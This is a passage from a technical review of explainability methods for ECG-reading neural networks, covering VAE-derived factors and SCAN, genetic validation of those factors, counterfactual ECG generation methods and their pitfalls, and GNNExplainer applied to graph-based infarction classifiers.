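*Dynamic prediction of malignant ventricular arrhythmias using neural networks* (Kolk, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,942 patients with implanted defibrillators. The model compressed the ECG limb leads into 16 factors and passed them, together with clinical data, to a forest of decision trees. With ECGs from repeated visits, it predicted dangerous arrhythmias with an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.64 for a model that used only data from the time of implantation. Explaining the predictions took two steps. Importance scores pointed to factors that affect the T wave, and traversals then showed how those factors change the ECG. An error in either step would give the cardiologist the wrong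 reason for a prediction.

### What each step costs

Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured how much predictive performance was lost at each step toward a readable model. They used 1,169,387 ECGs from 189,542 hospital patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, about a fifth of whom died within five years, and 2,202,555 ECGs from about 1.5 million primary care patients in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, where five-year mortality was 3.5%. They trained a VAE with 80 factors on both collections, then predicted age, sex and death within five years in Boston patients whose ECGs were not used to train the prediction models.

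The most readable model in the comparison is a symbol-concept association network (SCAN). *SCAN* (2017) introduced the method for pictures. A model that sees a few apples with the label "apple" finds out which factors the examples share, such as small, round and red, and ignores those on which they differ. In the ECG version, the label y might be an age of 80. SCAN is itself a small VAE, which encodes the label into the same 80 factors and maximises:

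L = E[log p(y|z_y)] − β × KL(q(z_y|y) ‖ p(z_y)) − λ × KL(q(z_x|x) ‖ q(z_y|y))

The first two terms are those of an ordinary β-VAE, applied to the label instead of the heartbeat. The third ties the label's factors, z_y, to the factors that the ECG encoder found for an actual patient with that label, z_x. It heavily penalizes SCAN for treating a value as unlikely when such patients do have it. The range for a factor must therefore be wide if its values vary widely among 80-year-olds, but can be narrow if they cluster, for instance around a long PR interval. The narrow ranges describe what the ECGs of 80-year-olds have in common.

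SCAN works in both directions between ECG and age. The ECG encoder finds the factors in a patient's ECG, and SCAN's decoder estimates the age from them. In reverse, SCAN's encoder finds the typical factors for an age, and the ECG decoder draws the corresponding heartbeat. A logistic regression can't work in reverse, because many combinations of factors give the same output.

The drawn heartbeats match known cardiology. With age, the PR and QT intervals lengthen, the QRS complex becomes wider and lower, and the heart's electrical axis turns to the left. A higher risk of death is associated with a broad QRS complex, flat or inverted T waves, and P waves that are hard to make out. This match is evidence that the drawings are plausible, but it doesn't show that the accurate deep networks use the same signs, since the drawings come from SCAN. Age and the risk of death also share some signs, such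 as the leftward axis, and a model trained on one label can't separate them.

The six models form a sequence from the most opaque to the most readable:

| Model | Age error (years) | Sex (AUROC) | Death within five years (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network on the ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Deep network on the median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Deep network on the rebuilt median beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
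| Small neural network on the 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model on the 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN on the 80 factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Using the median beat instead of the ten-second recording barely reduces performance for age and sex but reduces it by 0.03 for mortality. The median beat discards changes between beats, including heart rate variability, which several illnesses affect.

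Passing the median beat through the VAE worsens performance by another 0.73 years for age and 0.03 each for sex and mortality. The network and the type of input stay the same, so the loss must come from details that the VAE leaves out. A network trained on the original beats did about 9% worse on rebuilt ones, which indicates that it had relied on such details. A network trained on the rebuilt beats did about equally well on both.

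Some of those details may not be worth keeping. Patlatzoglou and colleagues mention pacemaker spikes and the faint, fast signals from muscle activity, which could be linked to the outcome by accident. The mains ripple in the invented hospital would be another example. A ripple out of step with the heartbeat mostly cancels out in the median beat, and a VAE tends to discard the rest. A model built on factors would then score worse on that hospital's patients but might do better elsewhere. All the accuracy figures come from Boston patients, so we can't tell from them how much of the lost accuracy came from discarding such details.

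Replacing the rebuilt beat with the 80 factors barely reduces performance. The largest loss on every task comes from then replacing the small neural network with a linear model, which raises the age error by 1.66 years, about half of the total increase, and lowers the AUROC by 0.07 for sex and 0.05 for mortality. Patlatzoglou and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the useful information lies in combinations of factors. But separating the factors might not be enough. If both a very short and a very long PR interval were dangerous, a linear model would miss the pattern even with a perfectly separated factor for the PR interval. An additive model with a curve for each factor, like the second stage of Zhou and colleagues' detector of structural heart disease, could represent the pattern and would still be readable. The comparison doesn't include such a model, so the loss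 needed for readability may be smaller than the one measured.

SCAN is more flexible than the linear model but does worse, by 0.72 years for age, 0.03 for sex and 0.04 for mortality. It models the typical ECG for a label and so ignores much of what distinguishes individuals. According to Patlatzoglou and colleagues, SCAN becomes more accurate if it learns several labels together, but they trained it on one at a time to keep the comparison simple.

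### Was the earlier claim wrong?

The two sets of results conflict less than Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest when they present theirs as a correction of the claim that factors from a median beat can match deep networks. The deep network in the FactorECG study also used median beats, so the comparison left out whatever the rest of the recording adds. For ejection fraction and mortality, van de Leur and colleagues used boosted trees on the factors, which also avoided the loss in performance from switching to a linear model. In the closest comparison in the Boston data, between the deep network on the median beat and the small neural network on the factors, mortality prediction falls only from 0.84 to 0.81.

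FactorECG used a linear model for the 35 standard diagnoses and lost only 0.02. Cardiologists define those diagnoses by visible features of the trace, which suit a VAE. Age, sex and the risk of death have no such definition, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks may not represent all conditions. A linear model on the factors therefore seems to be accurate for what cardiologists can already see and less accurate for what only a network can detect, which is where doctors most need an explanation.

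The Boston results bear on Rudin's argument that readable models need not be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. The Boston results show that one family of readable models, built on factors that a VAE learned without labels, performs much worse than a deep network on three tasks. They don't prove that every readable model would. Zhou and colleagues' partly readable detector, which works on named ECG diagnoses instead of unlabelled factors, slightly outperformed a deep network. Patlatzoglou and colleagues themselves name networks that learn concepts chosen by experts as an alternative.

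A hospital still has to choose among existing models. If it wants to find patients at risk of dying, a model with an AUROC of 0.76 will miss more of them or raise more false alarms than one with an AUROC of 0.87. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that where accuracy matters most, rigorous testing may be a better safeguard than readability, which is close to Ghassemi's position.

### Do the factors mean anything?

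Researchers can use genetic data to test whether a factor reflects biology without relying on a cardiologist's opinion. A genome-wide association study checks millions of common DNA variants, one at a time, for a statistical link with a trait, in this case the factor. If the factor were mostly noise or an equipment artefact, few variants would be linked to it.

Sieliwonczyk and colleagues ran such a study on their 20 factors in 31,118 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found 65 regions of the genome linked to at least one factor, compared with 51 for eleven ordinary ECG measurements from the same people. Of these regions, 27 were linked only to the factors and 13 only to the ordinary measurements. The genes involved are more active in the heart than in most other tissues. Factor 1, which closely follows the interval between the P wave and the QRS complex, was linked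 to rare variants in *SCN5A*, the gene for a sodium channel that helps to conduct the heartbeat.

The evidence for new regions is weaker. Using a looser threshold, the team picked 46 candidate regions that earlier ECG studies had not reported. Six replicated in 18,987 further participants, compared with about one expected by chance.

Only seven of the 20 factors had a correlation above 0.3 with any ordinary measurement. The others evidently capture something heritable that cardiologists do not routinely measure, such as notches in a wave or relations between leads. But genetic links can't show that a factor corresponds to a single biological process, because a blend of two heritable features is also heritable. Some factors that were unrelated across patients still shared much of their genetic basis, with genetic correlations of up to 0.79.

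Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025), in *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, found the same overlap when they adapted FactorECG to 41,927 UK Biobank participants. They warn that statistically independent factors do not correspond to separate biological functions. Surprisingly, 73 of the 164 genetic links in the main analysis came from 11 factors that the model barely uses. These factors change the drawn heartbeat so little that the original FactorECG study set them aside. Factors that contribute little to rebuilding the voltages can evidently still be biologically relevant, although Yeung and colleagues had no independent group in which to confirm the links.

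Their factors were also weakly related to the ejection fraction in these mostly healthy volunteers. Together with age and sex, all 32 factors explained 14% of the variation in ejection fraction, compared with 49% of the variation in left ventricular mass.

In *Deriving novel atrial fibrillation phenotypes using a tree-based artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography approach*, Gurnani, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) computed 51 factors from the first ECG after diagnosis for each of 20,291 Boston patients with atrial fibrillation. They arranged the patients on a branching tree, with similar patients near each other, and merged the branches into five groups. Compared with the average group, one had a 35% higher risk of developing heart failure, and another had an 11% higher risk of death. A third group had healthier hearts and lower risks. These differences remained after adjustment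 for age, sex, heart rate, QRS duration and other known predictors, so the factors contain information about risk beyond those predictors.

The team placed UK Biobank participants on the same tree, and the groups there had similar hearts. Most differences in future disease were not statistically significant, perhaps because only 2,344 of those ECGs came from people with atrial fibrillation.

It is less clear that the groups are subtypes of a disease. Most of the patients were in normal rhythm when the ECG was recorded, and the others were in atrial fibrillation, which removes the P wave. Gurnani and colleagues compared pairs of ECGs taken from the same patient within a month, before and after the rhythm changed. When patients returned to normal rhythm, 69% of the ECGs in the lower-risk group stayed in that group. When patients went into atrial fibrillation, their ECGs moved more often, mostly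 into the two groups associated with persistent fibrillation. Gurnani and colleagues suggest that some of these moves reflect real progression of the disease, but within a single month the missing P wave is a simpler explanation. They also concede that the biological meaning of the factors is "not straightforward", even with the traversals.

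## What do artificially altered ECGs reveal about a model?

A latent traversal shows how changing one factor alters the generated heartbeat, whether or not a classifier responds to the change. A counterfactual ECG is a patient's own recording with the smallest realistic change that moves a classifier's output to a chosen value, for example from an alarm to no alarm. A heat map highlights the T wave, while a counterfactual shows it taller or flatter, so a cardiologist can see the direction of the change as well as its location. However, a generative model has to produce the altered trace, and some of the changes may reflect that model's training data instead of the classifier.

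### What the search minimises

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines the counterfactual of a recording x as the closest recording x′ to which the classifier f gives a different label:

x′ = argmin d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is the distance between two recordings. The definition makes a precise claim about the classifier, which is that every recording closer to x than x′ gets the same label as x. Nobody can search every possible recording, so in practice software minimises a sum:

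L(x′) = loss(f(x′), target) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ u(x′)

The loss shrinks as the output approaches the target, d keeps the altered ECG close to the patient's, and u penalises traces that no real heart would produce. The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The invented network reads only the height s of the ST segment and the height r of the R wave, and its output is f = 3s + r²/2. For the patient with s = 0.1 and r = 1 millivolt, the output was 0.8. If the alarm stops at 0.5, flattening the ST segment completely would stop it with a change of 0.1 millivolts, while lowering the R wave alone would take 0.37 millivolts. The closest altered ECG that stops the alarm has an ST segment about 0.09 millivolts lower and an R wave about 0.03 millivolts lower, so a cardiologist would see a change almost entirely in the ST segment.

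Without the realism penalty, the search can change the classifier's output without visibly changing the ECG. Suppose the classifier's log-odds change by only 0.01 per millivolt for each of the 30,000 voltages in a ten-second ECG. Shifting every voltage by 0.005 millivolts, always in the direction that raises the output, adds 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 1.5 to the log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 18% to 50%. On standard ECG paper, 0.005 millivolts is a twentieth of a small square, so the two traces would look identical. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a paper on retinal photographs, points out that computing a sparse counterfactual is much like computing an adversarial example. A counterfactual, however, should show a meaningful change.

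An adversarial example describes the classifier correctly in one narrow sense, because its tiny shifts do change the output. But any counterfactual that reaches its target changes the output by construction, so *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) treats this as too weak a standard. The paper calls a counterfactual "faithful" only if it is also consistent with what the model has learned about the data.

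The realism penalty doesn't have to make the target harder to reach. In *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals*, Marks (2026) studied networks that estimate emotion from EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). With a basic objective, only 24.4% of the altered recordings reached the target class for arousal and 48.6% for valence (how pleasant the emotion is). A version that favoured changes typical of the target class, and then refined the result, reached 67.3% and 88.8%. The altered recordings also showed that both networks were sensitive to the edges of the time windows the EEG was cut into. No theory of emotion predicts this, so it is probably an artefact of the kind developers want explanations to find.

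### From a patient's ECG to an altered one

*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), an early small-scale study, trained a GAN on 5,000 single heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure. The GAN's output was the change to add to a beat. Medical AI, a company in Seoul, has since built generators for full 12-lead recordings. *CoFE* (Jang, Song and Jo, 2025) describes the procedure.

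They first trained a generator G on 300,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. G is a StyleGAN2, a type of GAN originally designed for images. It turns a latent code w (a list of numbers) into an ECG. A GAN has no encoder, so they also trained an encoder E to find the code from which G best reconstructs a given ECG x, by minimising the squared error ‖x − G(E(x))‖².

To explain a result, the software encodes the patient's ECG as w₀ = E(x), decodes it and passes the decoded ECG to the classifier. It then works out how each number in the code affects the gap between the classifier's output and the target, and nudges the code to narrow the gap:

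w ← w − η ∇ loss(f(G(w)), target)

The step size is η. After a set number of steps, the software decodes the final code into an ECG and overlays it on the original. Clinicians can use sliders to control the size of the change.

This loss contains only one of the three parts of the full objective. The search stays close to the patient's ECG because it starts at the patient's own code and stops after a limited number of steps, and the generator keeps the result realistic. Nothing in the loss prevents the search from changing the ECG more than necessary. The encoder also reconstructs the patient's ECG imperfectly, so the comparison that Jang, Song and Jo report, between the altered ECG and the original, includes reconstruction errors as part of the change.

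### GCX and its eight networks

*Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024) reported the method's main test earlier, under the name GCX, on eight networks trained on PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV. Six of the networks each estimated a simple measure in lead II: the height of the P, R or T wave, the PR interval, the time between beats (the RR interval), or how much that time varies. The seventh estimated the level of potassium in the blood from 238,262 MIMIC-IV recordings, and the eighth detected atrial fibrillation in PTB-XL. For each recording, GCX produced a "positive" counterfactual that raised the network's output and a "negative" one that lowered it.

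The six simple networks provide a test with a known answer, since a network trained to measure the T wave should depend on the T wave. Most of the heat maps that Wagner and colleagues tested failed a similar task. GCX changed the ECG in the right direction every time, with a taller wave, a longer interval or a more variable rhythm for a higher output and the reverse for a lower one.

This result is almost guaranteed for an accurate network, though. If the network measures T waves correctly and the altered ECG is realistic, a higher output means a taller T wave, whichever program generated the ECG. The test does rule out adversarial changes, which would raise the output without changing the T wave. It would be much more demanding if it also measured changes in other features. A faithful counterfactual for the T-wave network should not change the PR interval, for example, but the main results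 cover only the measure that each network estimated.

Potassium and atrial fibrillation have textbook signs but no single known answer. As the estimated potassium rose, the T wave became taller and more peaked, the PR interval lengthened, the P wave flattened and the QRS complex widened. As it fell, the T wave shrank, the P wave grew, the ST segment sank, and a U wave (a small bump after the T wave) appeared. As the probability of atrial fibrillation rose, the P waves disappeared and the rhythm became irregular. A saliency map of the potassium network highlighted the T wave but showed none of this detail.

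The CoFE study measured the changes in 1,000 recordings, with a new atrial fibrillation classifier:

| Network | Feature | Original ECGs | Altered ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Height of the P wave | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| Atrial fibrillation | Variation in the time between beats | 46 ms | 85 ms |
| Potassium | Height of the T wave | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium | Width of the QRS complex | 96 ms | 122 ms |

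A T wave three times its original height is a large change, which is consistent with a search that doesn't penalize distance from the original ECG. In a later summary of GCX, *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that every difference between original and altered ECGs was significant at p < 0.01. This result adds little, because the software was designed to alter the ECGs and a small but consistent shift is enough for significance.

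High potassium can also slow the heart and block conduction, but GCX's altered ECGs showed neither of these well-known signs. Jang and colleagues suggest that more varied data and a better potassium network might fix this. The network may not use those signs, or the generator may have been trained on too few examples to produce them, and the altered ECGs would look the same in both cases.

Almost all the GCX researchers work for Medical AI, and one of them founded it. They disclose this and say they cannot publish the proprietary algorithm that measured the ECG features. They recommend GCX mainly for networks trained well on established datasets, because a network that relies on artefacts may produce counterfactuals that contradict medical knowledge. This is a fair warning to doctors, but those counterfactuals would be useful to a developer looking for artefacts.

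### Borrowing from real patients

A program can alter an ECG by copying in segments of other people's ECGs instead of generating new heartbeats. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to explain a convolutional network that detects six abnormalities, including bundle branch block and atrial fibrillation. For an ECG that the network classifies as abnormal, the software finds similar ECGs that the network correctly classifies as normal. It then searches for the smallest set of segments it can copy from one of them into the patient's ECG to change the classification to normal. Across 149 abnormal results, it needed 2.93 segments on average, and usually two.

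Li and colleagues also asked whether an explanation carries over to other patients. They took a healthy person whom the network had wrongly flagged, found the segments that corrected the error, and copied the same segments into the ECGs of other healthy people with the same false alarm. Depending on the condition, this corrected between 43% (atrial fibrillation, with only eight people) and 58% (sinus bradycardia, a slow but regular heartbeat) of cases. They conclude that the network repeatedly makes the same mistake for the same reason. However, they did not test random segments from a healthy ECG, and any piece of normal ECG might push a borderline case back to normal.

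Seven clinicians rated how far each altered ECG made the signs of the disease more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average was 3.69, with 4.04 for right bundle branch block and 3.11 for sinus bradycardia. The paper gives the number of rated ECGs as both 47 and 60, and its acknowledgements list one of its authors among the participating clinicians. The clinicians were asked about the disease, not the network, so their ratings measure plausibility.

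Most clinicians rated four of the altered ECGs as misleading. One contained flat stretches, probably from a loose electrode on the person who supplied the segment. Another no longer showed signs of left bundle branch block, but its disturbed PR interval suggested a different conduction fault. In two cases of bradycardia, the heart rate was about 50 beats a minute both before and after the change. A clinician would call that a bad explanation of bradycardia, but if the network accepted the altered ECGs as normal, as the method requires, it was not relying on heart rate alone. That may be the study's most useful finding about the network.

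In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025) alter a patient's ECG using a library of only 27 real ECGs, called prototypes. They chose these from PTB-XL using SHAP scores and a measure of waveform similarity. The software finds the closest prototype with the target diagnosis and copies parts of it into the patient's ECG until the network predicts that diagnosis. One version first stretches the prototype so that its R waves line up with the patient's. Validity is the share of altered ECGs for which the network predicts the target diagnosis.

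| Version | Validity | Share of the signal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prototype | 100% | 98% |
| Parts of the prototype | 100% | 80% |
| Parts of the prototype, with R waves lined up | 81% | 78% |

The perfect score in the first row means little, because the software has replaced the patient's ECG with one that the network already classified correctly. Even the version that changes the signal least alters 78% of it, which is far from the smallest possible change. The software chooses which parts to copy first by how much the two ECGs differ at each point, with double weight near the R waves. The network's output determines only when the copying stops, so an altered R wave is weak evidence that the network relied on it.

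Validity in the lined-up version also varied by target, from 98.9% for a heart attack to 13.2% for hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), for which only 23 recordings had qualified as possible prototypes. The method needs R waves it can match beat by beat, so Mozolewski and colleagues warn that it has difficulty with irregular rhythms such as atrial fibrillation. The three experts they interviewed preferred seeing one altered ECG at a time. They were concerned when a change from normal to heart attack altered chest leads that did not fit any usual location of damage, but said some unexpected changes drew their attention to subtle features they might have missed.

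In *Counterfactual Explanations for Myocardial Infarction Classification from ECG Signals*, Refoyo, Calderon and Luengo report preliminary results for a heart-attack detector. Every altered ECG produced the target prediction, typically with changes in three to five places. The average realism score, computed with a separate autoencoder, was a middling 0.62.

### What the generator adds

Borrowed segments can be out of place, but a generator's mistakes are harder to see because its ECGs look coherent. A generator learns which features occur together, and it tends to change them together even if the classifier uses only one of them.

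Suppose the invented network's patient also has a T wave of 0.5 millivolts, which the network does not use. In the generator's training data, a raised ST segment usually comes with a tall T wave, so one number u in the latent code controls both. The generator draws the ST segment at 0.1u millivolts and the T wave at 0.2 + 0.3u, and u is 1 for this patient. The search lowers u to 0, and the network's output falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as intended. In the overlay, the ST segment has dropped by 0.1 millivolts and the T wave by 0.3. A cardiologist would conclude that the network relied mostly on the T wave, which had no effect on the output.

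Features of real ECGs are correlated in the same way. *Using Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery in Physiological Signals* (2020) describes simple networks that detected atrial fibrillation with 93.9% accuracy from the timing of the beats alone, 87.3% from the P wave alone and 95.5% from both. Because the two sets of features are highly correlated, a detector could rely almost entirely on either. A generator that has learned what atrial fibrillation looks like would remove the P waves and disturb the rhythm whichever set the detector relied on.

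The high-potassium ECGs raise the same question. In *ExECG*, a free software package that combines several explanation methods, Jang and Jo (2026) compared heat maps with a counterfactual for a potassium network. The counterfactual lengthened the PR interval, which the heat maps did not highlight. They take this as a sign that counterfactuals reveal clinically meaningful changes that heat maps miss. It is equally possible that the network ignored the PR interval and the generator lengthened it because a long PR interval often comes with a tall T wave in its training data.

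In Jang and Jo's atrial fibrillation example, the altered ECG raised the predicted probability from 0.0005 to 0.7712. Its P waves were weaker and its rhythm was irregular, as expected, but the shape of the waves also varied from beat to beat in a way that Jang and Jo say is not directly attributable to atrial fibrillation. The classifier may wrongly treat this variation as a sign of the disease, or the generator may have added it as a side effect. The 2024 GCX study, which Jang also led, reported that the QRS complex varied from beat to beat in its altered ECGs, but described this as typical of atrial fibrillation. Neither paper tested whether the classifier responded to the variation.

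*ExECG* also tests whole concepts by scoring how strongly a network responds to a set of example ECGs, where 0.5 is chance. The atrial fibrillation concept scored well above 0.5 in every layer of the detector. This test can't separate the P wave from the rhythm either, because the examples come from patients with atrial fibrillation and most of them have both signs.

A generator also can't produce features that were absent from its training data. If the invented hospital explained its network with a generator trained on clean ECGs from elsewhere, no latent code would add or remove the mains ripple. The search would have to lower the network's output in some other way, perhaps by narrowing the QRS complex, and the cardiologist would see a realistic, convincing change to a feature that the network barely used.

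### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment can separate the features that affect the classifier's output from those the generator merely tends to change. Researchers would take one feature that changed in the counterfactual, such as the height of the T wave, the PR interval or the width of the QRS complex, and alter only that feature by the same amount in the patient's original ECG. They would then record the classifier's output and repeat the test for each of the other features. In the invented example, lowering only the T wave would leave the output at 0.8, while lowering only the ST segment would bring it down to 0.5. It would also help to start from the counterfactual and restore one feature at a time, because some features may matter only in combination.

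*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on natural language processing, defines a criterion called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks one feature above another, changing the higher-ranked feature must have the larger effect on the model's output. The paper calls this a necessary condition, so an explanation that meets it could still be unfaithful in other ways.

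*ECG-RSI* (2026) describes software that measures an ECG's intervals and wave heights, changes one of them (for example by prolonging a normal PR interval), and measures again to check that the edit worked. It was built to produce practice questions for an ECG-reading model, not to explain a classifier. Changing the PR interval requires a clear start to both the P wave and the QRS complex, and complex diagnoses are harder to edit because they involve more than intervals.

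The GCX, CoFE and ExECG studies compare their altered ECGs with textbook signs but do not report testing a classifier by changing one feature at a time. These isolated edits can be unrealistic. For example, a very wide QRS complex with a normal T wave is rare, and a classifier may react oddly to it just because it is unfamiliar. The disturbance tests of heat maps have the same problem. Isolated edits work best for features that vary independently among real patients. T-wave height is a good candidate because it differs a lot between healthy people.

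A harder version of GCX's known-answer test would avoid this problem. *Using Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery in Physiological Signals* describes a way to train a network without letting it use a chosen set of features. Researchers could train an atrial fibrillation detector that can't use beat timing, then use the generator to produce a counterfactual for it. If the rhythm still became irregular, the irregularity would have to come from the generator.

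Another check is to run the altered recording through other classifiers. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* used a diffusion model to alter images of tumour tissue, then tested them on classifiers built on three independent image models. The outputs of all the classifiers shifted in the intended direction, which an adversarial change aimed at one network would probably not achieve. Diffusion-based counterfactuals seem to be further along for such images than for ECGs, where most work uses GANs or borrowed recordings, but the check would suit ECGs equally well. With Arends and colleagues' sets of ten networks, for example, researchers could alter an ECG to change one network's output and then run it through the other nine. Agreement would show that the change looks like the disease, but not which part of the change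 the first network had used.

### From an altered heartbeat to a sign in real patients

Researchers looking for new signs of disease can rely less on the generator by measuring the sign in real ECGs. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, linked the ECGs of a Swedish region to death certificates and trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. Its AUROC was 0.872 on patients not used in training. They then used a generative model to change a low-risk patient's heartbeat, step by step, into one with a higher predicted risk.

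The altered heartbeat had a tilted electrical axis, which cardiologists already associate with heart disease. It also had a feature in lead aVL that Obermeyer and colleagues believe nobody had described before. The last part of the R wave was slurred, where the low-risk beat had a sharp downward S wave. A saliency map marked the same region but did not show what was distinctive about it.

They measured the slur by averaging how much the voltage changes from one sample to the next between the peak of the R wave and the end of the QRS complex, so a slurred beat scores low. In real Swedish and American ECGs, low scores predicted a worse outcome even after adjustment for heart rate, intervals and axis, and the effect was about as large as that of the tilted axis. In the smaller Taiwanese sample, the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant.

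The slur is therefore a real feature of patients' ECGs, not just an invention of the generator, and it carries information about their risk. But the regressions relate the slur to patients' outcomes, not to the network's output, so they don't show that the network relied on it. Networks trained on a single lead ranked patients almost as well as the 12-lead network did. Information about risk therefore seems to be spread across the ECG, and the slur in aVL may be only a small part of what the network uses.

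## How are graph networks that read the ECG explained, and do the explanations hold up?

Counterfactual ECGs show how a network's output responds to the shape of a wave, while explanations of graph neural networks (GNNs) usually score larger units, namely stretches of each lead and the links between leads. An explanation might consist of V1, V2 and V3 and the connections among them. Cardiologists also use leads to locate damage, so they can easily compare such an explanation with a textbook. Finding out whether the network relied on those leads takes a different kind of test, which the main studies of ECG graphs don't report.

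### From a ten-second ECG to 300 nodes

In *xGNN4MI*, Maurer, Hempel and colleagues (2026) published an open-source program that turns a 12-lead ECG into a graph, classifies it and explains the result. They trained it on the 15,895 PTB-XL recordings that a person had validated.

The program cuts the ten seconds into 25 patches of 400 milliseconds. At 250 samples a second, each patch of each lead holds 100 voltages, which become the features of one node. With 12 leads, that makes 300 nodes. At 75 beats a minute, one beat lasts as long as two patches, but the patches are not aligned with the heartbeat, so a cut can fall anywhere, even in the middle of a QRS complex.

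Within each patch, links join the six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) to one another and the six chest leads (V1 to V6) to one another. Leads I and aVF also connect to V4 and V5, so information can pass between the two groups. Each node also connects to the same lead in the next patch. The graph has 34 links within each patch and 288 between patches, for a total of 1,138. Every patient's graph has the same links, and only the voltages differ.

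The classifier is a graph convolutional network (GCN), which updates all the nodes at once in each layer:

H′ = ReLU(D̃^(−½) Ã D̃^(−½) H W)

H is a table with one row of numbers per node. Ã is a 300 × 300 table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked, and also a 1 for each node's link to itself. D̃ holds the number of links each node has, W contains the weights learned in training, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. For a single node i, the formula becomes:

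hᵢ′ = ReLU( Σⱼ hⱼ W / √(dᵢ dⱼ) )

The sum runs over node i and its neighbours, and d is the number of links a node has, including its link to itself. In the middle of the recording, the node for lead II has five limb-lead neighbours, two neighbours in time and itself, so its d is 8. Lead III also has a d of 8, so its message to lead II gets a weight of 1/√(8 × 8) = 0.125. Lead I has a d of 10 because of its two links to the chest leads, so its message gets 1/√(8 × 10) = 0.112. These weights depend only on the layout of the graph, and training does not change them.

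After five such layers, each node holds information from all 12 leads and, within its own lead, from up to two seconds on either side. The program then puts the numbers from all 300 nodes into one list, which a final layer turns into a diagnosis.

### How GNNExplainer chooses its subgraph

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers have adapted heat-map methods such as Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation to graphs. Maurer and colleagues instead used GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), a post hoc method designed for graphs. It looks for a small part of the graph that is enough for the network to produce the same output.

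The formal objective is to maximise the mutual information between the network's output Y and the chosen part of the graph, which consists of a subgraph S and selected features Xₛ of its nodes:

MI(Y, (S, Xₛ)) = H(Y) − H(Y | S, Xₛ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the network gives one diagnosis a probability of 1, and highest when all the diagnoses are equally likely. Because the network is already trained, H(Y) is constant, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty in the network's prediction.

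No computer could try every subgraph. Each of the 1,138 links can stay or go, so the number of combinations has 343 digits. GNNExplainer therefore gives every link a value between 0 and 1 instead of simply keeping or dropping it. These values form a soft mask Mₑ, and a second mask Mₓ does the same for the voltages:

A′ = A ⊙ Mₑ and X′ = X ⊙ Mₓ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so a link with a value of 0.3 passes on 30% of its message. The masks start with random values. GNNExplainer runs the masked graph through the unchanged network and computes a loss, which in practice looks like this:

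loss = −log P(c | A′, X′) + λ₁ × (sum of the mask values) + λ₂ × (entropy of the mask values)

The first term grows when the network assigns a lower probability to c, the diagnosis it gave for the full graph, after the graph is masked. The second penalises large explanations, and the third pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. The software repeatedly adjusts the masks to lower the loss, typically for up to 200 rounds according to Maurer and colleagues. The links and features with the highest mask values are the explanation.

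Suppose the network gives a patient a 90% probability of an anteroseptal infarction, a heart attack affecting the front of the heart and the septum. Removing the link between V1 and V2 lowers the probability to 40% and raises the first term from 0.11 to 0.92. Removing the link between II and III lowers the probability only to 88% and raises the term by 0.02. If keeping a link adds a penalty of 0.1, GNNExplainer keeps the first link and drops the second.

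This procedure has trouble with duplicated information, which is common in an ECG. Lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, and aVR is the average of I and II with its sign reversed, so III and aVR are enough to calculate the other four limb leads. If the network can get the same evidence from several sets of leads, GNNExplainer needs to keep only one of them, and the random starting values may decide which.

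Masking by multiplication also hides evidence that consists of a flat line. A normal ST segment lies close to zero, as does the stretch where a P wave is missing in atrial fibrillation, so multiplying either by a mask value barely changes it. Ying and colleagues recognised that features with values near zero could look unimportant, so they replaced masked features with values sampled from the data. The formula that Maurer and colleagues give uses only multiplication.

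### What xGNN4MI highlighted

Maurer and colleagues trained the same architecture on two tasks. The first was to sort ECGs into five broad classes (normal, infarction, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy, and changes in the ST segment or T wave), and the second was to distinguish between anteroseptal infarction, inferior infarction and normal ECGs.

| Task and test data | AUROC | Recall for healthy people | Recall for infarction |
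|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, PTB-XL | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Infarct location, PTB-XL | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 anteroseptal, 0.62 inferior |
| Infarct location, SHIP | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.69 anterior, 0.94 inferior |

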